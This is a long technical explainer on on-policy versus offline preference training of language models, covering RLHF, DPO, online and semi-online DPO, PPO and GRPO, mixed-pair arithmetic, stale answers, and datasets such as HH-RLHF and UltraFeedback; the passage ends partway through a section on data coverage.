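# On-policy sampling: when an alignment algorithm generates its own training data

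## What does it mean to train a language model on its own answers?

On-policy sampling means training a language model on answers it has just written. Developers use it late in training, once the model can produce fluent text, to get answers that judges consider more helpful, more honest or less harmful. The model writes two or more answers to a question, a judge marks the best one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. The simpler alternative is to train the model on a fixed collection of judged answers gathered before training began.

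Whether a model trains on a fixed dataset or on its own answers affects where its values come from. "Values" here means consistent tendencies in its answers, such as how blunt or soothing it is, or how readily it refuses risky requests. With a fixed dataset, anyone can look for the source of these tendencies in the training data. When the model generates its own training data, the complete dataset doesn't exist until the run ends, and its contents depend partly on how the run went.

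### Policies, imitation and comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers $y$ for any prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Sampling an answer means drawing one at random from this distribution.

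Suppose a user asks a model, "My friend gave me his novel to read and I thought it was bad. What do I tell him?" The model advises kind vagueness 90% of the time and frankness 10% of the time. (A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings, but two kinds of answer are enough for the arithmetic.) That 90/10 split is a small piece of the policy and also a value in the sense above.

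A model fresh from pretraining on web text is a poor assistant because it continues documents instead of answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that had further training, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

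The usual first step towards such an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed. The team hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

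Imitation shows a model what to write but not what to avoid, and good demonstrations take a lot of work to produce. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Most later training therefore uses comparisons, also called preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as preferred. The judge that marks it may be a human rater, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict what raters would prefer.

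### Reward models and RLHF

To turn such choices into something an algorithm can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the gap between two scores fixes how often the judge prefers one to the other:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

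The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

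*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single score per answer cannot express circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Its method does not assume that such a score exists, but the two standard methods below do.

The older of the two is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to a set of comparisons, choosing its parameters so that the recorded judgements come out as probable as possible under the formula. They then adjust the policy to earn high reward without straying too far from where it began:

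$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and the first term is the average reward of the policy's answers to them. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of answer it learned from,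 and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

The subscript $y \sim \pi$ means that the average runs over answers written by the policy being trained, so the policy has to keep generating new answers as it changes. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their PPO dataset contains 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the policy wrote the answers during training.

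### What the objective asks for

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is the starting policy with the probability of each answer multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of the reweighted probabilities over all possible answers. This policy is optimal because, for a given prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

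In the bad novel example, suppose the judge's reward for frankness is 1 higher than for vagueness, and the starting model is frank 10% of the time. The optimal model is frank 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. For the same rewards, how strongly the model favors frankness depends on $\beta$ and on how often the starting model was frank. An answer to which the starting model gave zero probability keeps zero probability at any reward.

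This optimum depends only on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, not on a dataset or the order in which comparisons arrived. Real training only approximates it. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible text, and nobody has the true reward, only a finite number of judgements about particular answers. The source of the data matters because it determines which answers are judged.

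### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to do away with the separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward, namely how much it has raised the log-probability of an answer over the reference policy, times $\beta$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a set of comparisons. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

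$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the other is $y_l$ (the loser). The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises the loser's. At the first step the policy and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance of a correct ranking is one half. From then on, each pair's weight in the gradient depends on how wrong the model's ranking still is. The weight is close to 1 if the model firmly ranks the loser above the winner, and close to 0 if it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

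This loss involves no sampling from $\pi$. It needs two answers and a label for which one is preferred, and it works whoever wrote the answers. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, the reference policy writes both answers before training, though they add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. Some developers train on other models' answers instead. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from one model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and the rejected answers from a far smaller one. A developer can also use the same loss on answers that the policy has just written, a variant called online DPO.

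### Who wrote the answers, and when did the judge see them?

Whether training is on-policy or off-policy depends on which model wrote the answers. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict definition, under which training is on-policy only if both answers in a comparison come from the policy as it stands at that step. Answers the model wrote before training began therefore become off-policy after the first update, because the update changes the model.

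The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) calls training online if the judge's verdicts arrive during training, and offline if they were all stored beforehand. It adds that neither property belongs to an algorithm itself, so DPO can be run either way.

Online feedback and on-policy sampling usually occur together, because new answers need new judgments. Feedback can be online while the sampling is off-policy if, during training, a judge marks answers from an older checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model) or from another model. Both papers describe this as possible but rare. On-policy sampling with offline feedback hardly exists, because a judge cannot assess an answer before the model generates it.

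| Method | Who writes the answers | When the judge marks them | On-policy? | Online? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Any source, before training | Before training | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | The model as it stood at the start of the round | Between rounds | Only at the start of each round | In batches |
| Online DPO | The current model | At every step | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO | The current model, or one a few updates old | At every step, by a reward model | Yes, or nearly | Yes, though the reward model usually learned from stored comparisons |

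Some researchers would fill in the table differently. In iterative DPO, developers generate a dataset of answers, train on all of it, and then generate a new dataset with the improved model. Guo and colleagues count this as on-policy and online, though by their own strict definition it is on-policy only until the first update of each round. Rosset and colleagues call a similar arrangement "batched on-policy" and concede in a footnote that this abuses the terminology, especially since some of their answers come from a stronger teacher model, GPT-4.

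*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats offline and online training as two ends of a range. A copy of the model writes the answers, and this copy is refreshed after every $s$ updates. At $s = 1$ the run is online DPO. If the copy is never refreshed, the run is offline DPO on the starting model's answers. The paper calls everything in between semi-online. This is probably the most useful way to think about on-policy sampling, since answers can be more or less stale.

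Researchers dispute the last row of the table for another reason. PPO trains on fresh answers, but the reward model that scores them is typically fixed before the run begins. Gao and colleagues note that some researchers classify RLHF with a fixed reward model as offline because they don't consider the model a real environment to interact with. Gao and colleagues call it online, as does most of the literature.

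"On-policy" also has a common looser meaning. According to Lambert's glossary, work on preference data has come to use the term for answers from the version of the model that enters preference training, such as the checkpoint just after SFT. Tülu 3's "on-policy" preference data fits this looser meaning, since the model wrote some of the answers and a larger pool of other models wrote the rest. Lambert's own account of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, extends the term further, to samples from R1-Zero that the developers used to fine-tune another model in the same family. A stored dataset can remain "on-policy" in this looser sense for a year without changing, whereas in the strict sense it stops being on-policy after the model's first update.

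### Two teams with the same recipe

Two hypothetical teams start from the same model, with the same 1,000 prompts, the same judge and the DPO loss. Team A has the starting model write two answers to each prompt, has the judge choose between them, and trains on those 1,000 comparisons ten times. Team B also goes through the prompts ten times, but on each pass the current model writes two new answers for the judge to compare, so Team B trains on 10,000 comparisons in total. If the model has become franker about bad novels by the fifth pass, the judge is then choosing between two frank answers, a choice it seldom faced for Team A.

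Lanchantin and colleagues ran something close to this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts that real users had put to ChatGPT, using the DPO loss and one fixed reward model to judge answers throughout. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval, where OpenAI's GPT-4-1106 compared their answers with those of a baseline system. After a correction for answer length, the offline version had a win rate of 53% and the online version 83%. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because in some configurations they updated the reference policy along with the model that wrote the answers, which changes the training target. Still, it shows that two runs with so much in common can produce clearly different models.

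Whether the two teams used the same training data depends on what "training data" means. Team A's file existed before the first update, and an outsider could have read, criticised or edited it. Team B had only prompts at that point. If "training data" means the prompts, both teams used the same data, and any difference in the two models' values comes from the method. If it means the comparisons, the teams applied the same loss to different data, and the difference comes from the data.

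Team B could save its 10,000 comparisons as a dataset. The experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) rely on the fact that an online algorithm is an offline algorithm applied to the data that the online run generated. But nobody at Team B chose those comparisons. The model wrote the answers in them, and each earlier comparison had changed the model, so a second run with different random draws would have produced a different dataset.

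## How does an online run produce its own comparisons?

Team B's 10,000 comparisons come out of a short loop that runs thousands of times. Guo and colleagues, whose paper is the usual reference for online DPO, wrote it down in a few lines. With $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters at step $t$, one pass goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a fixed set.
2. Sample two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the current model $\pi_{\theta_t}$.
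3. Ask the judge which is better, which turns the two answers into a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.
4. Compute the gradient of the DPO loss on that pair and take one step, from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.

The next pass samples from $\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}$. In practice, each step used a batch of 128 prompts. The judge scored every pair in both orders, and the two scores were averaged, because language models used as judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

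The experiment that tested the algorithm used Google's PaLM 2-XS as the policy and the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones, each with an existing dataset of human preferences. Offline DPO trained on the stored answers and human labels, while online DPO used only the prompts. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries 64% of the time and the offline model's 8% of the time, with the rest tied. The split was 59% to 20% on helpfulness and 60% to 4% on harmlessness.

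Those margins are large, but a good part of online DPO's advantage came from its judge. The two methods differed in the source of their labels as well as the freshness of their answers. Offline DPO learned from human labels, and online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's. When Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS to judge the summaries instead, online DPO won only 36% of comparisons against offline DPO, with Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator. Human raters scored the same two models about equal.

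### What the gradient leaves out

In offline DPO the parameters appear only in the loss, since the answers already exist. In online DPO they appear twice: the model writes the answers, and the loss then measures how the same model ranks them. For one prompt, the average loss is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\, \ell(y_1, y_2; \theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss once the judge has marked the winner. The product rule splits the gradient into two parts:

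$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \cdot \nabla \log \big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell]$ describes how to re-rank the pairs already sampled. The other term describes how changing the parameters would change which pairs are sampled. Guo and colleagues keep only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell]$ by putting a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant, on both the sampling and the judging.

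Omitting this term simplifies the computation and removes a way for the loss to fall without the answers getting any better. The loss is low on pairs that the model already ranks as the judge does, so including the term would push the model towards writing such pairs.

The stop-gradient leaves the updates' effect on later comparisons out of the gradient calculation, but the updates still change those comparisons as a side effect. No term in the algorithm selects them.

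### PPO and GRPO

RLHF with PPO has the parameters in the opposite place. The reward model's score for a given answer does not depend on $\theta$, so, leaving the KL penalty aside, $\theta$ matters only through which answers the model writes. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

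Training makes an answer more likely if its reward $r$ exceeds the baseline $b(x)$ and less likely if the reward falls below it. The difference $r - b(x)$ is the answer's advantage. PPO trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, so PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt. A PPO run therefore scores answers one at a time and produces no comparisons. Comparisons were used earlier, to train the reward model.

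Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common in training reasoning models, does not use a value function. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the baseline is the group's mean reward. Most versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An answer's advantage therefore depends on the other answers in its group, so GRPO is in effect a comparison method. With a group of two, and ignoring length corrections and the KL penalty, it raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one by equal amounts. Online DPO's update has the same direction, but it shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

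Both PPO and GRPO estimate how a change in the parameters would alter the average reward of the model's answers. Neither they nor online DPO estimates how those altered answers would affect the rest of training.

### Which answers meet

Before an online run begins, people choose the prompts, the judge and its guidelines, the starting model, the loss and the sampling settings. The run then determines which answers the model gives to each prompt, and therefore which answers the judge compares.

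People can redirect an online run by changing a sentence in the judge's instructions. Guo and colleagues trained three models on the helpfulness task, varying only those instructions. When the judge was told to prefer helpful answers, the model's answers averaged about 120 tokens. The average fell to about 90 with "helpful and short" and to about 40 with "helpful and very short". Quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 to 3.26 on the raters' five-point scale, though even the model with the shortest answers scored slightly above the starting model.

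Length is an easy case, however, because two samples from a language model nearly always differ in length, so the judge could apply its preference to almost every pair. Samples differ less reliably on many other values. If both answers to the question about the friend's novel recommend kind vagueness, the judge has to choose on other grounds, such as tone or completeness, and the pair adds no data on whether it prefers frankness.

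*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states the limiting case as a theorem, that a DPO update does not change the probability of an answer that has no chance of appearing in the comparisons. This is not literally true of a neural network, because all answers share the same parameters and training on one wording shifts the probabilities of others. But the loss contains no term for the missing answer, so its probability can change only as a side effect of training on other answers. The same limit applies to an online run, where the judge can reward only answers that the model writes.

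Pan and colleagues show that when an answer does appear, the change in its probability depends on the answers it is compared with. It becomes more likely if it beats them more often than the current model implies it should, and less likely if it beats them less often. A moderately frank reply could gain probability early in a run, when its rivals are evasive, and lose it later against better frank replies, even if the judge stays the same.

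### How often does a mixed pair come up?

A mixed pair is a comparison whose two answers differ on the value at issue. How often one occurs is simple arithmetic. Take a rare stance on the novel question, such as telling the user to ask the friend what sort of feedback he wants, and suppose that 2% of the model's answers take it. Two independent samples differ on it if the first takes the stance and the second does not, or the reverse:

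$$2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0392$$

So about one pair in 25 can provide a direct training signal about the stance. In general, if a fraction $p$ of answers take the stance, the probability that $n$ samples include both answers that take it and answers that don't is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$.

| Share of answers taking the stance | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
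| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 14.9% | 27.6% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 30% | 42.0% | 75.2% | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the judge's reward is 1 higher when the stance is present than when it is absent, so that it prefers the stance in 73% of mixed pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs on questions of this kind, a model that takes the stance 2% of the time produces about 39 mixed pairs, of which roughly 29 favour the stance and 10 count against it. At 30%, there are 420 mixed pairs, which split about 307 to 113. The judge's preference is the same in both cases, but the second model produces more than ten times as many mixed pairs, so early progress speeds up later progress.

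At 98%, the rate is back to 3.9% because the other stance now seldom appears. Once a run has settled on a value, it produces few comparisons that could move it away from that value, so a change in the judge's guidelines would take a long time to show.

Mixed pairs are even rarer with real prompt sets, because most prompts have nothing to do with the value in question. If one prompt in a hundred involves that value, a run with Guo and colleagues' batch size would produce a mixed pair about once every twenty steps at 2%, and about once every two steps at 30%.

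### Settings that change the odds

Several routine engineering choices move these figures. Developers usually make them for speed or stability, with no particular value in mind.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$ the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a setting below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9 and Lanchantin and colleagues at 1.0. If a single token decided the stance in the example, a temperature of 0.9 would cut the rarer stance's share from 2% to 1.3%, and the mixed-pair rate from 3.9% to 2.6%. At 0.7 the mixed-pair rate would be 0.8%. Lambert gives 0.7 as the low end of the temperature range for rejection sampling, a related method that fine-tunes the model on its own top-scoring answers. At any temperature other than 1, the sampling distribution differs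 slightly from the policy's own, so even answers generated by the current policy are slightly off-policy.

Sampling more answers per prompt makes a rare stance more likely to appear, as the table shows, but DPO still needs two of those answers to compare. Choosing two of eight at random brings the rate of mixed pairs back to 3.9%. The usual rule is to pair the answer that the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for general instructions. If the stance strongly raises or lowers the score, nearly every group that contains both kinds of answer yields a mixed pair, and the rate approaches 14.9%. If the stance has no effect on the score, answers that take it are no more likely than others to score highest or lowest, and the rate stays at 3.9%. Pairing the best answer with the worst therefore gives extra weight to whatever affects the scores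 most, including the reward model's flaws. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on general instructions, the reward model was biased towards long answers, and the trained model's answers generally grew longer during training, so later comparisons were between longer texts than early ones.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of pairing on Reddit summaries. They sampled four answers instead of the standard two and kept only the best and worst. The reward gap between winner and loser roughly doubled, and the model reached the same measured quality in half as many steps. At that quality, however, it had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence.

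For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped a problem if the model's attempts were all correct or all incorrect. In one set of runs, this filter removed about half the problems in each batch. GRPO effectively skips such problems too, without an explicit rule, because identical rewards make every advantage zero.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports how often groups were mixed when training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In ordinary training, 38% of groups were all correct, 25% were all wrong and 38% were mixed. A filter on the prompts raised the mixed share to 51%, mainly by dropping groups that would have been all correct. This gave each batch more usable signal, but across 18 new runs the filter made no detectable difference to the result at this model size and on these tasks (a gap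 of −0.0004, with an interval of about 0.01 either way).

A filter changes which prompts shape the model by dropping those on which the model already behaves uniformly and keeping those on which it still varies. Which prompts it keeps changes as training proceeds. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that on mathematics the model's next-token entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, fell sharply in every regime except the offline one, though they add that the offline measurement used old answers and might have missed a fall. The drop was smaller on general instructions. A model with less varied answers produces fewer mixed groups, so training itself can exhaust the supply of informative comparisons.

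### Stale answers

In the loop at the start of this section, the current model writes every answer. Large runs relax this requirement because writing answers and updating parameters run best on separate machines, and strictly alternating between them leaves one set of machines idle while the other works.

Semi-online training samples responses from a copy of the model that is refreshed only every $s$ updates. On AlpacaEval, Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run scored 53% and their online run 83%. Their semi-online runs came close to the online score, with 79% at $s = 5$ and 82% at $s = 10$. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, even $s = 100$ matched the online run (59% correct for both, against 54% offline). On general instructions, though, training at $s = 100$ was too unstable to use.

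Runs with scores this close may still have seen different comparisons. A stale copy produces mixed pairs at the rate the model did at the last refresh. If a stance has since climbed from 2% to 30% of the model's responses, the copy still produces mixed pairs only 3.9% of the time. The feedback described above still occurs, but it advances in jumps when the copy is refreshed.

Asynchronous training generates answers and trains on them at the same time, so the model learns from answers that a slightly earlier version wrote. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much this delay affects results. They had a small model write $N$ batches of summaries before training on them one after another, so that the last batch was $N-1$ updates old. With PPO, results at $N = 2$ were close to those at $N = 1$ and declined as $N$ grew further. Online DPO was the least affected by delay, and at $N = 64$ it was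 the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. When they plotted PPO's quality against its distance from the starting model, the runs at every $N$ fell on roughly the same curve. By that measure, stale data slowed learning but didn't change the quality the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. These two measures are coarse, though, and two models could match on both and still differ on a particular value.

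A chatbot trained from Llama 3.1 8B with a delay of one step matched the strictly on-policy version and took 38% less time to train. Both won 57.2% of comparisons against human-written answers.

Later systems build a limit on the delay into their design. *DORA* (2026) requires $v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$, which means that the version number of the model in training may exceed that of the model that generated answer $i$ by at most $K$. A single batch can then mix answers from several versions. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, sets the limit at one update for its specialist runs. The system tags each answer with the version that generated it and discards any that are too old. It also loads new parameters while answers are still in progress, so one version can start an answer and the next can finish it. Because no single policy produced such an answer, it cannot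 be classified exactly as on-policy or off-policy.

The standard correction for staleness is the importance weight, the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. An answer that the current model is twice as likely to give counts double. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as the delay grows, a few of these weights become very large and a handful of answers dominate the update. They track this with the effective sample size, usually defined as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. In a batch of 100 answers where one has weight 50 and the others weight 1, it is about 8.5. They lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls sharply, which kept training stable on answers up to 128 steps old. They worked on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, but the same arithmetic would apply to training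 on values.

Lambert explains that training cannot be exactly on-policy, even with no delay. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model do the arithmetic differently, so identical parameters give slightly different probabilities. Many runs also update the model several times on each batch. Tülu 3's PPO stage used four updates per batch, except for the largest model, which used one for stability.

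### Two open pipelines

Commercial developers seldom publish these settings. The developers of the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 published theirs, and the two pipelines use self-generated data at different points.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes preference data that was completed before DPO began. For each prompt, four models drawn from a larger pool wrote one answer each. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the winner, and a random lower-rated one became the loser. The developers call 19,444 of the pairs on-policy, meaning that one answer in each came from Tülu 3's own SFT checkpoint. In another 96,911 pairs, on the same family of prompts, other models wrote both answers. Adding the on-policy pairs improved the benchmark average. But the checkpoint wrote its answers only once, so $s$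 was infinite, and most pairs included none of its answers.

The team also tried pairing stored answers in new combinations. This expanded a public dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but the resulting model was no better on average. Re-pairing old answers adds comparisons but, unlike fresh sampling, gives the judge no new behaviour to evaluate.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a fixed stage of DPO, on the pairs of strong and weak Qwen 3 answers mentioned earlier, followed by an online stage. The online stage used a variant of GRPO on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat. Automatic checks supplied the reward where an answer could be verified, and a language model judged the rest. When all the sampled answers to a prompt earned the same reward, the system discarded them and kept sampling until the batch was full again. Of the prompts the developers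 chose, training therefore used only those where the model's answers earned different rewards.

About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts in the DPO stage were safety prompts, while safety was not one of the four areas of the online stage. The 7B reasoning model's average on the safety tests rose in both stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 with DPO and then to 70.7 by the end of the online stage. The three-point online gain is small, and it may have come from general chat prompts that occasionally touched on safety, from better reasoning, or from closer attention to instructions. The list of prompts doesn't show which, because the rewards went to answers the model wrote during training, after the developers had drawn up the list.

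## What changes when the comparisons come from a fixed dataset?

Developers who use a fixed dataset can read every comparison before training starts. Two public datasets of such comparisons are HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, and UltraFeedback, from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University.

### Who wrote the answers and who judged them

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") consists of conversations between paid crowdworkers and Anthropic's models, most of them with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a worker typed a message, received two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from that answer. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful answer. On the "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the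 more harmful answer.

Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. At an early stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The workers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* with ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models answer each one. They drew the four at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. To make the answers differ more, they also added a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to each model's instructions. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side on the same four qualities as in Tülu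 3's preference data. The version commonly used in DPO experiments pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the others, as Tülu 3 does.

Anyone who trains on these sets today is using judgements from 2023 or earlier, about answers from the models of that time.

### Counting and rebalancing

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, tried to identify which human values HH-RLHF contains. Five annotators labelled each of 6,501 texts from the dataset with one of seven values. Information seeking was the most common at 37%, followed by wisdom and knowledge at 31%. Justice and human or animal rights was the least common at 3%, or about 200 texts. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole dataset. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels across three datasets and judged 84% to be correct.

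The audit counted values in winning and losing answers alike, so its figures show how often a value appears but not which answers the raters preferred. To find out what the dataset could teach a model about frankness, someone would have to take the pairs in which only one answer is frank and count how often that answer won. This is at least possible with a fixed dataset, and the count stays the same however the model changes during training.

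A developer can also count the comparisons of each type in a fixed dataset before training. Bai and colleagues' data, taken together, has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. A developer who thinks that ratio is wrong can change it before spending anything on training.

Researchers can also change only one answer in each pair. Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. When the worst answer was always the loser, replacing a low-quality winner with the best answer raised the trained model's AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the loser while keeping the best answer as the winner mattered much less, with scores between 33.6 and 36.5.

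*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a result that seems to conflict with this finding. It splits UltraFeedback by whether strong, middling or weak models wrote the answers, and finds little difference in overall performance between the three subsets. The two findings may be compatible, since every subset still used the best answer that its group of models had produced. Both experiments required control over who wrote the answers.

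A fixed dataset also allows a clean comparison of two algorithms, because both can train on identical pairs. Two online algorithms that start from the same model will train on different answers once their updates differ.

### Traces of earlier training runs

The contrast with online training has a limit, because the answers in a fixed dataset also came from trained models. HH-RLHF shows this most clearly. Bai and colleagues gathered it in three batches:

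- For the first batch, of 86,000 comparisons, the workers talked to a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- For the second, of 54,000, the same model usually wrote 16 candidates at a time, and a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) selected among them. That preference model had learned from the first batch.
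- The third, of 22,000, came from RLHF models that Anthropic retrained roughly once a week, for about five weeks, on the growing collection.

The third batch came from a slow online run with human judges. The answers that workers compared in the fifth week depended partly on what workers had chosen in the first. Choices also affected the rest of each conversation, because the chosen answer became part of the next prompt. In red-teaming, workers picked the more harmful answer, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers pick the better answer instead.

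UltraFeedback contains similar traces of earlier training. The models that wrote its answers include ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which had all been trained with RLHF. GPT-4 also wrote some of the answers, and it judged all of them. If earlier training gave ChatGPT a soothing manner, UltraFeedback's comparisons include soothing answers. A new model trained on the dataset cannot change its contents, but the values in those answers and judgments still come from earlier training, and most details of that training are not public.

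### Answers that never appear in the data

A dataset can only compare the answers it contains. Coverage measures how serious this limit is. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it for the case where the reference policy wrote the dataset's answers. A policy $\pi$ is covered if there is a finite number $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

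The ratio is large when $\pi$ often gives an answer that the data rarely contain, and infinite when the data never contain it. Global coverage means that a single $C$ bounds the ratio for every policy that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.
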